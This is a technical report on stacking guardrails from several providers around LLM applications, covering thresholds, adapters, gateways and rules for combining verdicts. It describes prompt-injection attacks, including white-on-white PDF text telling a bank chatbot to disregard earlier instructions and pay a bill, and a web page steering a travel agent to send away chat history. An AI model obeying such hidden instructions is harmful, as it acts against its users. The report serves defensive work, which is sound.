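# Combining Guardrails from Several Providers to Protect Large Language Model Applications

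## What is a guardrail, and what does it mean to combine several?

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and search tools on these models, and they want to prevent these products from explaining how to build a bomb, repeating a customer's card number or obeying a stranger. One way to do this is to add a guardrail, which is a check that runs outside the model, inspects its input or output, and can allow, block or change it. A guardrail's provider is the company, laboratory or project that makes it, whether it comes as code, as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or as a hosted service. Many developers run several guardrails on the same application. This set is called a stack, and the guardrails in it may come from one provider or many.

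Model developers also train safety into the model's weights by rewarding it for refusing certain requests. Someone who builds an application on a rented model usually cannot change that training, but can put a check in front of the model or behind it. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a checker for the actions of AI agents, makes the usual case that an external check needs no retraining and catches mistakes that the trained model still makes. The two defences work in series. A jailbreak is a prompt that an attacker writes to make a model ignore its safety training, and Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define it as successful when the guardrail allows the text and the model still produces something harmful. They therefore count the attacks that get past the guardrail separately from those that end in a harmful answer. The first number can be much larger, since the model may refuse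 a prompt that the guardrail let through.

### Where guardrails sit

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, lists five places where a guardrail can be applied. In a bank's chatbot, an input guardrail would inspect the customer's message before the model receives it. A retrieval guardrail would inspect the documents that the application fetches to help the model answer, such as the bank's fee schedule. A dialogue guardrail would keep a multi-turn conversation on its permitted course. An execution guardrail would inspect tool calls, which are the model's requests to other software, for instance to transfer money, and their results. An output guardrail would inspect the answer before the customer reads it. NVIDIA says input and output checks are the most common.

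Besides blocking a message, an input guardrail can alter it by masking sensitive data or rephrasing it, as NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* explains. A guardrail's position determines what text it can inspect. An input check that blocks a message avoids running the model, but an innocent question can still draw a harmful answer, which only an output check can catch.

### Kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrails are pattern rules. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, recognises a payment card number as a string of 12 to 19 digits that also passes a checksum, an arithmetic test that most random strings of digits fail. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists dozens of such recognisers, from bank account numbers to national identity codes. Pattern rules are fast and predictable, but they miss a card number that a customer spells out in words.

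A small classifier is a model trained to read a text and return a score. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptGuard 2, which Meta released in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both are small enough to run without a graphics processor. Meta narrowed it to detecting explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling a language model to ignore its previous instructions, because their wording follows patterns that a small model can learn.

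A guard model is a trained model that classifies text as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the best-known ones are language models that write out their verdict. To build *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) further trained a general model with 7 billion parameters on three quarters of a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses, keeping the rest for testing. Its input is a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a second line with the codes of the categories violated. The probability that the model gives to its first word serves as a score. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo; the question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning. Since the policy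 is part of the input, a developer can rewrite it without training anything, but the model may not apply an unfamiliar policy as well as the one it was trained on.

A developer can also prompt a general model to act as a judge instead of using a specialised one. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, did this with GPT-4o and three other commercial models, using three instructions of increasing length. The shortest listed ten kinds of violation and asked for a 0 or a 1. The longest told the model to work through the request, the possible violations and the likely intent before judging. On a collection of attacks, GPT-4o took about one second per prompt with the short instruction and almost five with the long one. The small classifiers in the same test took less than a tenth of a second.

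Hosted moderation services differ from all these mainly in who runs the model. The developer sends text to the provider, which runs the model and returns a verdict. OpenAI's free moderation service returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. The company advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so rules that rely on particular scores may need recalibrating.

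Sources classify guardrails differently. Wang and colleagues distinguish only rules, statistical models and language models, while *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, puts programmable toolkits in a separate class.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A guardrail turns a score into a decision by flagging any item that scores above a set threshold. *Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator* (Misiura, Xu and Dahlem, 2025) shows a typical configuration file for Red Hat software, in which the default threshold is 0.5. Any threshold leaves two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that a guardrail or stack lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

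The table below uses invented counts for one guardrail that scores 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, let through | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, let through | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 200 | 800 | 3% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 950 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 75 | 25 | 10 | 990 | 25% | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches seven more harmful messages but flags 150 more harmless ones. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 flags 40 fewer harmless messages but lets 15 more harmful ones through. The guardrail is the same in every row. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) points out in its formal definitions that a guard that blocks every output never misses a harmful one, while a guard that passes every output never raises a false alarm.

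A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate that goes with it. Models with similar summary scores can also have very different miss rates at the same false-alarm rate, as PromptGuard 2 and its predecessor show. On an English test set that Meta built from data outside the training set, the older model scored 0.987 and the larger new one 0.98 on a standard measure that summarises performance over all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect. But when Chennabasappa and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the older model missed 78.8% of the attacks and the newer one missed 2.5%. Outsiders cannot check these figures because the test set is private, but the need to report both rates does not depend on them.

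Commercial services sit at very different points on this trade-off. Kumar and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall as a guardrail makes more errors on a test set. On a set of advanced jailbreaks, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 0.994 and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 0.077. On a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT prompts, Bedrock scored 0.112 and Azure scored 0.995. I would not read these scores as a ranking of the two products, because they date from 2025, hold for the settings used in the test, and come from researchers at Enkrypt AI, whose own guardrail was among those compared. They do show that a service can look excellent or useless depending on which error the test set exposes.

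### One message to a bank's chatbot

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot about an invoice, giving their account number and attaching the invoice as a PDF. The invoice came from a fraudster, who added a line in white text on the white page telling the model to disregard all earlier instructions and pay the bill without asking the customer to confirm. This is a prompt injection, an attack that redirects a model by hiding instructions in data it reads. Chennabasappa and colleagues give white-on-white text in a PDF as a standard example. The customer cannot see the line, but the software that extracts text from the file passes it to the model with the rest of the text.

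If the bank runs only a personal-data detector, the detector finds the account number by its pattern and checksum and replaces it with a placeholder. The hidden line contains no name, number or address, so it matches none of the detector's rules. The model receives the line intact and may act on it if it can make payments.

If the bank runs only an injection detector, the application can drop the attachment, because the phrase about disregarding earlier instructions is the kind of wording such detectors learn to flag. But the account number isn't an attack, so it reaches the model unmasked, and it leaves the bank if another company hosts the model. A hosted moderation service might well pass the whole message, since OpenAI's thirteen categories include neither personal data nor prompt injection, and a polite question about a bill contains nothing hateful or violent.

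The bank therefore needs both detectors, but not necessarily two providers. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) notes that production systems often keep separate stacks for content moderation and personal data, and presents one small model that does both in a single pass.

### Three things called layering

Developers call all sorts of stacks "layered", and the word covers three arrangements that bring different benefits.

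One way to combine guardrails is to use different checks for different risks, as in the bank example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) claims that no deployment relies on a single guardrail architecture. The usual sequence it describes starts with a lightweight pattern filter, followed by a guard model that checks meaning and validators that check business rules and output format. It adds a dialogue layer where conversations may escalate over several turns.

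Another way to combine guardrails is to run several checks for the same risk. The bank could run two injection detectors from different makers on the same PDF, in case one catches wording that the other misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studies a stack of seven guardrails that all defend against jailbreaks.

The remaining arrangement puts checks at different points. Inan and colleagues designed Llama Guard, for example, so that the same guard model can assess the customer's question and then the chatbot's answer.

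Real stacks mix these. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe a scenario in which a travel-planning agent reads a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions to send away the user's chat history. PromptGuard 2 scans the page as it arrives. If it misses the attack, a second guardrail inspects the agent's reasoning and halts the agent when its goal drifts from planning a trip to summarising private conversations. Both guardrails come from Meta, and they check for the same risk at different points.

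These arrangements should be distinguished because some give a stronger reason than others to add another provider. A single provider can cover several risks, and a single guardrail can run at several points. But running the same classifier twice on the same text returns the same score, so a developer who wants a second opinion on one risk needs a different guardrail, and another provider is the obvious place to look for one. The case for using several providers is therefore mostly a case for running several checks on the same risk. Providers do also specialise. *Introducing any-guardrail*, an announcement by the software company Mozilla.ai, observes that a single guardrail model usually tries to defend against only a subset of harms, so a developer may have to use several providers just to cover all the relevant risks.

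The value of a second guardrail depends on error correlation, the extent to which two guardrails make errors on the same items. At a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail in the table missed ten harmful messages. A second guardrail can reduce that number only by flagging some of those ten, however well it does on the other ninety, and it adds false alarms of its own.

### From moderation services to connecting software

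The oldest of these tools were built for human conversation. Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, launched Perspective in February 2017 to score online comments for toxicity, according to Campus Technology's *Google Debuts Troll-Fighting AI Tool to Moderate Online Comments* (2017). Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the service's last day as 31 December 2026. When Inan and colleagues released Llama Guard in December 2023, they argued that such services suited chatbots poorly because each enforced one fixed policy, did not distinguish the user's words from the assistant's, and gave developers no weights to adapt. Other laboratories followed with open guard models, and *Opir* (2026) traces their development through Llama Guard 2 in 2024 to NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in 2025. With so many guardrails available, each with its own input and verdict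 formats, developers needed software to connect them. Meta published LlamaFirewall, which lets developers add new detectors, in April 2025. Misiura and colleagues described Red Hat's orchestrator that summer, and Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail provides a common interface to guardrails from different makers.

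## Which open-source software connects guardrails from different providers, and how does it work?

Open-source projects connect guardrails in four ways. A library gives the application one way to call any guardrail. A framework runs a chain of checks, usually inside the application. A gateway checks traffic on its way to the model, and an orchestration service calls guardrails that run on their own servers. All four rely on adapters, which are code that translates between a common format and a particular guardrail's inputs and outputs.

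Some projects only handle translation and leave the decision to the application. This makes guardrails interchangeable but does not combine them. An orchestrator also calls several guardrails, collects their verdicts and enforces one decision.

### A common interface: any-guardrail

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is a Python library. A developer picks a guardrail by name and passes text to the "validate" function. The basic installation described in *Quick Start* offers only one guardrail, built on the company's general interface to language models, and the developer adds optional packages for the rest. Every guardrail returns the same kind of object, so developers can swap one for another without changing their application code, according to *Types*. The object's main field, "valid", is true or false. Other fields hold a score, an explanation, harm categories and positions in the text, and any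 that the guardrail doesn't fill stay empty.

When Mozilla.ai launched the library, it covered only open-source guardrails, and *Introducing any-guardrail* named closed-source providers as a next step. The company has since added them, and its catalogue, *Guardrails*, now lists both downloadable models and hosted moderation services. It includes about a dozen detectors for prompt injection, safety classifiers for Polish and Korean, and a personal-data detector that returns character positions. The downloadable models run on the developer's own machines. For a hosted service, the library sends the text to the provider. DepScope's *any-guardrail* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use.

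Mozilla.ai built the library so that people could try and compare guardrails, and it still does only that. The reference page for its main class, *AnyGuardrail*, lists functions that create a guardrail, look up its properties, filter the catalogue (by vendor or API key requirement, for example) and show which models a guardrail supports. None of them takes several guardrails and returns one verdict. In the usage example on the *any-guardrail* page of PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software, the application reads the "valid" field and decides whether to call the language model. The library saves developers the work of writing adapters, but a developer who wants two guardrails to act together has to create both, call both and write the rule that combines their answers.

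### Frameworks: Guardrails AI, LLM Guard and NeMo Guardrails

Guardrails AI is the name of both a company and its Python framework. In the framework, guardrails are called "validators", and developers attach them to an object called a guard. The company advertises more than 65 validators built by its community, and for years it distributed them through its own registry, the Guardrails Hub. Those listed on PyPI include a validator that checks whether an answer is valid JSON (a common data format), one that relies on an independent profanity library, one that deletes competitors' names from an answer, and one that wraps Llama Guard. A developer can therefore combine Meta's guard model with a plain word filter in the same guard.

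The framework runs in the developer's own cloud or data centre. Guardrails AI used to run servers that validators could call when they needed a large model. It has ended that service, and its *Migrating to 0.11.0* tells developers to run those models locally or to host them and give the validator the address. Version 0.11.0 also retires the Hub's registry and turns each validator into an ordinary PyPI package, which developers can install without an account.

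LLM Guard, from the security company Protect AI, is a toolkit of scanners. According to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, it has 15 for inputs and 20 for outputs. A developer lists the scanners to run, such as those for personal data, leaked passwords, prompt injection and toxicity, and passes the list and the prompt to a single function. The function returns an edited prompt and the scanners' results, and the application decides whether to continue. One scanner replaces personal data with placeholders and stores the originals in a "vault", and another puts the originals back into the model's answer. Running a chain of checks is easier with LLM Guard than with any-guardrail, but the scanners come with the toolkit, so the number of scanners in a chain overstates the variety of their makers.

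NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails gives the developer more control over what happens between checks. The developer lists models and guardrails, which NVIDIA calls "rails", in configuration files and can also write flows in Colang, a small language that NVIDIA designed for describing conversations. For example, a flow might give a fixed reply to a customer who mentions a lost card. The toolkit runs as a Python library or as a server, and rails can be custom Python functions, NVIDIA's own checks or calls to other companies' services. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24 mention integrations with Cleanlab, Fiddler, Google Cloud and the security company F5.

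In that version, NVIDIA also stopped the toolkit from inferring a rail's decision from a bare true, false or number. A rail now returns an explicit outcome: allow, block or transform. Developers can also set up several "self-check" rails, which ask a language model to judge the text, and give each its own prompt and model. These rails run in the order of the configuration file and stop as soon as one blocks. A developer could therefore have models from two laboratories judge the same message, and NeMo Guardrails would combine their verdicts by blocking the message if either one blocks it.

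### Gateways: LiteLLM and Portkey

A gateway is a server between an application and the companies whose models it uses. The application sends its requests to the gateway, which forwards them. Developers first adopted gateways to switch between models and track spending. Gateways are also a convenient place for guardrails because every prompt and answer already passes through them.

LiteLLM is a gateway that runs as a container on the developer's own servers. Its published list of integrations has around forty outside products, including Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Azure Content Safety, Google's Model Armor, OpenAI's moderation service and Presidio. The list also includes Guardrails AI and IBM's FMS Guardrails, so one piece of connecting software can call another. A developer registers each guardrail in the gateway and sets whether it runs before or after the model call.

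Integrations differ in which traffic they check. The one for Lakera, which makes prompt injection detectors, works only on ordinary chat requests. It doesn't cover traffic over the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, so an agent that reads web pages through such tools would need another check for that traffic.

LiteLLM can also combine verdicts by running guardrails as a pipeline. In *v1.81.12*, the notes for a preview release, Dholakia and Jaff describe an editor in which each step has one action for a pass and another for a fail. The action can be to go to the next step, block the message, or allow it. If a cheap classifier flags a message, the gateway can send it to a better guardrail instead of blocking it.

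Portkey took a similar approach. In *Open Sourcing Guardrails on the Gateway Framework*, the company says it has no expertise in guardrails and will offer those of partner companies. Its own contribution is to let the gateway use a guardrail's verdict on an input or output to decide how to route the request, for instance to a different model. Developers can run the open-source gateway themselves or use Portkey's hosted version.

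Ben, in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, makes the main argument for gateways over libraries. A library runs only where developers call it, and they may forget to do so in a new background job or agent. A gateway checks everything that passes through it, whatever programming language the application uses. Ben works for Grepture, which sells a gateway, but the point holds regardless. However, a team with its own key to a model provider can bypass the gateway by sending requests directly. Ben concedes that gateways usually lack the less common checks, such as tests for bias.

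Frameworks and gateways overlap. For example, Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, places NVIDIA's toolkit in front of a banking agent as a proxy, without changing the agent's code.

### A separate service: FMS Guardrails Orchestrator

With IBM's FMS Guardrails Orchestrator, each guardrail, or "detector", runs on its own server, the language model runs on another, and the orchestrator routes requests among them. Red Hat packages the orchestrator as the TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator for OpenShift AI, its platform for running models on a company's own machines or in a cloud.

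The developer writes a file with the network address of the model and of every detector, plus a default threshold for each detector. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails* also describes an optional second file that defines presets. A preset is a named combination of detectors with its own web address, so a bank could give its public chatbot a strict set of detectors and an internal tool a lighter one, using the same detector servers. Within a preset, two input detectors can't use the same server, and neither can two output detectors. A developer who wants Red Hat's pattern server to look for both card numbers and email addresses therefore has to list both patterns under a single detector.

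Any server that follows IBM's detector format can connect. Red Hat supplies a server that checks text for patterns, and software that wraps text classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where laboratories publish model weights. A hosted service with a different format would need a small server in front of it to translate between the two formats.

The orchestrator does enforce decisions. According to Misiura and colleagues, it first sends the user's text to the chosen detector. If the detector finds something, the user gets a warning and the model never receives the text. Otherwise the model answers, and the orchestrator checks the answer in the same way. It can also run detectors on a text without involving a language model.

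### What an adapter does

Guardrails return very different kinds of output, and the adapter has to convert each one to the common format. For example, a classifier returns a probability, a guard model writes text, and a pattern detector returns character positions.

A classifier from Hugging Face typically assigns a probability to each of several numbered labels. The label numbers don't indicate which labels mean "safe", so Red Hat has the developer list the safe ones. If a model has four labels and the list contains 0 and 1, a prediction of 2 or 3 counts as a detection. By default, only label 0 is treated as safe, so a model that uses 0 for "harmful" would flag safe text and let harmful text through until someone changed the setting.

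Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, gives its verdict as text. According to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard*, a page of the any-guardrail documentation, the adapter for the model's third version puts the prompt, and the answer if there is one, into Meta's template and runs the model. It then searches the model's output for "unsafe", ignoring case. If it finds the word, it sets "valid" to false, extracts the category codes, removes duplicates and adds a description to each code, such as violent crimes for S1. It keeps codes it doesn't recognise, without a description, in case Meta adds categories later.

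This adapter leaves the score empty. Inan and colleagues took a score from the probability of the model's first word, but a developer who uses any-guardrail gets only a yes or a no and can't adjust the threshold. The adapter also treats any reply from the model without the word "unsafe" as a pass, which would include a garbled reply. By contrast, NVIDIA recently changed NeMo Guardrails to report an unreadable verdict as an error instead of counting it as a successful check.

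The pattern detector's output needs the least interpretation. Red Hat's *Using FMS Guardrails for AI safety* gives the example "my email is test@domain.com". For this sentence, the detector returns a start of 12, an end of 27, the type "EmailAddress" and a score of 1.0. The start and end values mark exactly where the address is, so an orchestrator can replace it with a placeholder.

The table shows the three verdicts in a common format modelled on any-guardrail's. The classifier's probability is invented.

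| Guardrail | Its own answer | Flagged | Score | Category | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | 0.93 for "injection" | Yes | 0.93 | Prompt injection | None |
| Llama Guard 3 | "unsafe", then "S1" | Yes | None | S1, violent crimes | None |
| Email pattern | Start 12, end 27, score 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 | Email address | 12 to 27 |

Values in the same column aren't necessarily comparable. The pattern's 1.0 means that the text matched, while the classifier's 0.93 is a model's estimate, so their average would have no clear meaning. A shared "category" column also doesn't give providers the same harm taxonomy, the list of the kinds of content a guardrail should detect. Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories and OpenAI's service has 13, and a common format doesn't by itself establish which of them correspond.

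Either the developers of the connecting software or the guardrail's provider can write the adapter. Mozilla.ai writes and maintains one for each guardrail it supports. It has left out Llama Guard 4 because that model also processes images and needs software that its library doesn't install. IBM published a format that detector makers can follow. LiteLLM maintains dedicated integrations and also offers a generic interface through which companies such as Pillar Security connect their own products.

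### The path of one request

In this version of the earlier example, the bank sends its chatbot's traffic through a gateway that runs a personal-data detector and an injection classifier on the input and Llama Guard on the output. The customer again asks about an invoice, but this time the invoice contains no attack.

1. The application extracts the text of the PDF and sends it, along with the customer's question and account number, to the gateway. The gateway holds the request and looks up which guardrails apply to it.

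2. An adapter prepares a call for each input guardrail. For a detector server in IBM's format, it puts the message in a list called "contents" and adds parameters, such as the patterns to look for. A hosted service would need different field names and a key.

3. The gateway calls the guardrails and waits. If one of them doesn't answer, the gateway either lets the request through, which is called fail-open, or blocks it, which is called fail-closed.

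4. The adapters parse the replies and translate them into the common format. The personal-data detector has returned the positions of the account number. The injection classifier has returned 0.04, well under its threshold of 0.5.

5. The gateway acts on the verdicts. It replaces the account number with a placeholder, records the detection in its log and lets the request continue. With the fraudster's invoice the classifier might have returned 0.97, and the gateway would have sent back an error at this point.

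6. The gateway sends the masked text to the language model, which writes an answer that refers to the account by its placeholder.

7. An adapter gives Llama Guard both the question and the answer, so that it judges the answer in context. If Llama Guard flags it, the gateway can block it, or it can ask the model for another answer and check that one too.

8. The gateway puts the account number back where the placeholder stands and returns the answer to the application, which shows it to the customer.

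Products differ most at the fifth step. Some guardrails on LiteLLM's list can only allow or block a request. One from the company Alice can also replace the flagged text, or record the detection and let the call through. LiteLLM's own guardrail for sensitive data can reroute the request to an on-premises model.

Restoring the original data at the end is harder than it looks because the software has to record which placeholder stands for which value and keep different customers' values apart. LLM Guard stored this mapping in the memory of the running program. As Ben points out, developers then had to manage it themselves, and a large application runs in several copies that don't share memory. LLM Shield Proxy, another product on LiteLLM's list, keeps the values in a store inside the customer's own deployment, and the company that hosts the language model never receives the originals.

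An agent repeats much of this path many times. Each time it calls a tool, it sends the result to the model in a new request, which gives the gateway another chance to inspect the result.

### Running guardrails one after another or all at once

An orchestrator can call its guardrails in series or in parallel. In series, each guardrail waits for the one before it, so the delays add up. But the orchestrator can stop as soon as one guardrail blocks the text and skip the remaining calls, as NeMo Guardrails does with its self-check rails. A later guardrail can also work on text that an earlier one has edited. If the bank masks account numbers first, it can send the message to a hosted moderation service without sharing those numbers.

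When guardrails run in parallel, they all start at the same time, and the total delay is roughly that of the slowest. NVIDIA added an engine that works this way in version 0.21 of its toolkit, and the *Release Notes* for that version say that developers have to switch it on. The engine runs checks for content safety, topic and jailbreaks together. If the configuration contains flows that it doesn't support, the toolkit falls back to the older engine.

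Calling guardrails in parallel can cause errors when more than one edits the text, because the positions they return all refer to the original message. For example, if the orchestrator replaces a 15-character email address with the 7-character "[EMAIL]", everything after it moves 8 places to the left, and the positions returned for a later phone number now point to the wrong characters. The orchestrator can avoid this by making the replacements from the end of the message backwards, provided the flagged stretches don't overlap. If a guardrail rewrites the whole message instead of returning positions, there may be no safe way to merge its version with another's, and the two guardrails then have to run in series.

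For these reasons, many stacks need to run masking first and then several classifiers in parallel. LiteLLM's pipelines add conditions to a series, so that a slow guardrail runs only on messages that a fast one has flagged. This saves time on ordinary traffic, but the slow guardrail never examines an attack that the fast one missed unless the developer also sends it the messages that passed.

### Checking an answer while it streams

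Chatbots usually stream an answer, showing it a few characters at a time as the model writes it, which spares the user from waiting many seconds. Streaming also rules out the simplest way to check an output, which is to hold the complete answer until the guardrails have finished.

Pattern rules can miss a match that is split between two pieces of text. Suppose the bank's chatbot wrongly includes the card number 4111-1111-1111-1111 in an answer, and the orchestrator checks the text in pieces as it arrives. If one piece ends after the first eight digits, Presidio's card rule matches neither that piece nor the next because neither contains the full number, and the customer sees the whole number.

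The orchestrator can guard against this by holding the most recent text in a buffer and checking it together with the text that follows. A few dozen characters are enough for card numbers. Guard models need far more, because the meaning of a sentence can depend on a later paragraph. For example, an answer that opens with a harmless account of how cheques work could turn into instructions for forging them. A longer buffer catches more of these cases but makes the user wait longer, and a buffer as long as the answer is the same as not streaming.

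Repeated checking also takes more computation. Checking a 500-word answer after every 50 words means running the guard model ten times instead of once, and each run has to process the question and everything written so far to keep the context. A classifier trained on finished answers may also misclassify half a sentence.

When a guardrail blocks a response mid-stream, the user has also already seen the beginning of it. The application can stop the text and show a warning, or delete what is on the screen, but the user may have read or copied it by then. The orchestrator can't request a better answer from the model without the user noticing.

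Some guardrails are designed for streaming output. One in Mozilla.ai's catalogue checks an answer token by token, a token being the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at each step. Such a guardrail doesn't need to reread the whole text for every new token, but it has to check each token before the next ones are written. Orchestrators are also adding support for streaming. LiteLLM 1.81.12 extended its agent guardrails to streaming output, and NVIDIA made streaming output rails fail closed, which means the answer stops if the check itself breaks down.

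A bank could reasonably turn streaming off for answers about account balances, since they are short and users would not wait long. Users value streaming most for long answers, which are also the hardest to check in pieces.

### The projects in late 2026

Several of these projects changed owners or direction in 2026. Palo Alto Networks (2026), a large security company, completed its purchase of Portkey on 29 May and presents the gateway as an addition to Prisma AIRS, its product line for securing AI. It had already bought Protect AI, the maker of LLM Guard. According to Ben, LLM Guard's repository became read-only on 9 July, so the code remains available but nobody fixes faults in it or updates its detection models.

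Harvey (2026), which makes AI agents for law firms, announced on 9 September that it had bought Guardrails AI and that the team would start work on Harvey's own products immediately. In the announcement, Harvey praised the open-source framework but did not commit to maintaining it. The Hub had closed shortly before the purchase. Guardrails AI's migration guide set the cutoff for 6 August, while AI Engineer's *Guardrails AI*, which cites company sources checked on 28 August, gives 25 August. Both dates have passed, so older installation instructions that rely on the Hub should no longer work.

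Red Hat now recommends NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails instead of the FMS orchestrator, which it labels "legacy" and plans to deprecate in a future version of OpenShift AI. Red Hat's *New features and enhancements* reports full support for NeMo Guardrails from OpenShift AI 3.4, after a trial period in version 3.3. Red Hat's comparison of the two suggests that one reason may be flexibility. The FMS orchestrator follows fixed sequences from a configuration file and leaves all detection to outside servers, whereas NeMo Guardrails can run checks internally, call outside services and follow programmed flows.

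The version given for any-guardrail comes from a tag on Mozilla.ai's own benchmark results, so a newer one may exist.

| Project | Design | Licence | Release and status | Owner | Combines verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any-guardrail | Library | Apache 2.0 | 0.7.4 or later; active | Mozilla.ai | No, it makes guardrails interchangeable |
| Guardrails AI | Framework | Apache 2.0 | 0.11.0; Hub closed in August 2026 | Harvey, since September 2026 | Yes, within a guard |
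| LLM Guard | Framework | MIT | 0.3.16 (May 2025); archived in July 2026 | Palo Alto Networks, through Protect AI | In part: it runs the chain, and the application decides |
| NeMo Guardrails | Framework and server | Apache 2.0 | 0.24.1; active | NVIDIA | Yes |
| LiteLLM | Gateway | MIT, with some paid features | Active; pipelines since 1.81.12 | LiteLLM | Yes |
| Portkey | Gateway | MIT at launch | Becoming part of Prisma AIRS | Palo Alto Networks, since May 2026 | Yes, and it can route on the result |
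| FMS Guardrails Orchestrator | Separate service | Apache 2.0 | Legacy in OpenShift AI | IBM; packaged by Red Hat | Yes |

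## How do several verdicts become one decision?

Suppose the bank runs three injection detectors, each from a different maker, on the same PDF. Two flag it and one doesn't. The orchestrator needs a rule that turns the three verdicts into one action. Different rules can produce very different error rates, even with the same three guardrails.

### Counting flags

The simplest rules count how many guardrails flag a message. Under the any-block rule, the stack blocks the message if at least one guardrail flags it. Under the majority rule, more than half must flag it, and under the all-must-flag rule, every one must. The stack would block the bank's PDF under the any-block and majority rules but let it through under the all-must-flag rule. With only two guardrails, the majority and all-must-flag rules are the same, because more than half of two means both.

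Assume that each of the three guardrails has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and that they err independently. An error by one on a message then doesn't change the chance of an error by another.

The calculations below assume three guardrails that each miss 10% of harmful messages and flag 5% of harmless ones, with independent errors. An any-block stack misses a harmful message only if all three guardrails miss it, which happens 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. It flags a harmless message if any of the three flags it, which happens 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of the time. An all-must-flag stack misses 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of harmful messages and flags 0.05³ ≈ 0.01% of harmless ones. A majority stack misses a harmful message when two or three guardrails miss it, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. By the same formula, its false-alarm rate is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

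| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Let through, of 1,000 harmful | Flagged, of 10,000 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guardrail alone | 10% | 5% | 100 | 500 |
| Any-block | 0.1% | 14.3% | 1 | 1,426 |
| Majority | 2.8% | 0.7% | 28 | 73 |
| All-must-flag | 27.1% | 0.01% | 271 | 1 |

The majority rule beats a single guardrail on both kinds of error here. This advantage depends on the guardrails making errors independently, which I assumed only to make the arithmetic possible. If the three guardrails made identical errors, every rule would have a 10% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and two of the guardrails would be redundant. Real guardrails fall between these two cases, depending on how correlated their errors are.

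A developer can reduce the any-block rule's false alarms by raising each guardrail's threshold. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5%, each of three independent guardrails has to stay at about 1.7%, and each will then miss more of the content it should block than before.

The names of these rules in configuration files can be misleading. *Guardrails*, a documentation page for the open-source Fortified LLM Client, shows a stack with the setting "all_must_pass", which is the any-block rule because a message has to pass every check. Another example on the same page shortens the setting to "all". A developer who read that as "all must flag" would think the stack was lenient when it actually uses the strictest rule.

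### Any-block and majority on real detectors

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both rules on prompt injections aimed at web agents, which are programs that browse websites for a user. Five detectors each examined 991 malicious pieces of text, such as forum comments and pop-ups, and 2,707 harmless ones of similar kinds. PromptArmor asks GPT-4o whether the text contains a malicious instruction. Known-answer detection tells a language model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text. It flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the word, since the model has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. DataSentinel is a specially trained version of this method. The other two detectors were Meta's PromptGuard 2 and a simple classifier. In a parallel test, five image detectors examined 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images, most of them screenshots.

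The table gives true-positive rates (100% minus the miss rate) and false-positive rates, which are another name for false-alarm rates.

| | True positives, text | False positives, text | True positives, images | False positives, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 27.7% (PromptArmor) | 0.1% | 38.1% (GPT-4o with a prompt) | 0.2% |
| Any-block | 30.8% | 1.7% | 49.8% | 13.8% |
| Majority | 5.9% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |

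On text, at these rates, the any-block stack caught 31 more attacks than PromptArmor alone and flagged 43 more harmless pieces. Of 31 malicious emails and messages, the stack caught 22 and PromptArmor caught 17, but on the forum comments the other four detectors caught no attacks that PromptArmor missed. On images, the stack caught far more attacks than the best single detector, but it also flagged about one harmless image in seven.

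The majority rule did worse on text than three of the five detectors did alone. Known-answer detection and the simple classifier caught no attacks, so the majority rule blocked an attack only when all three of the others flagged it. A guardrail that never flags anything makes it harder for the others to reach a majority, whereas under any-block it wastes time and money but doesn't let more attacks through.

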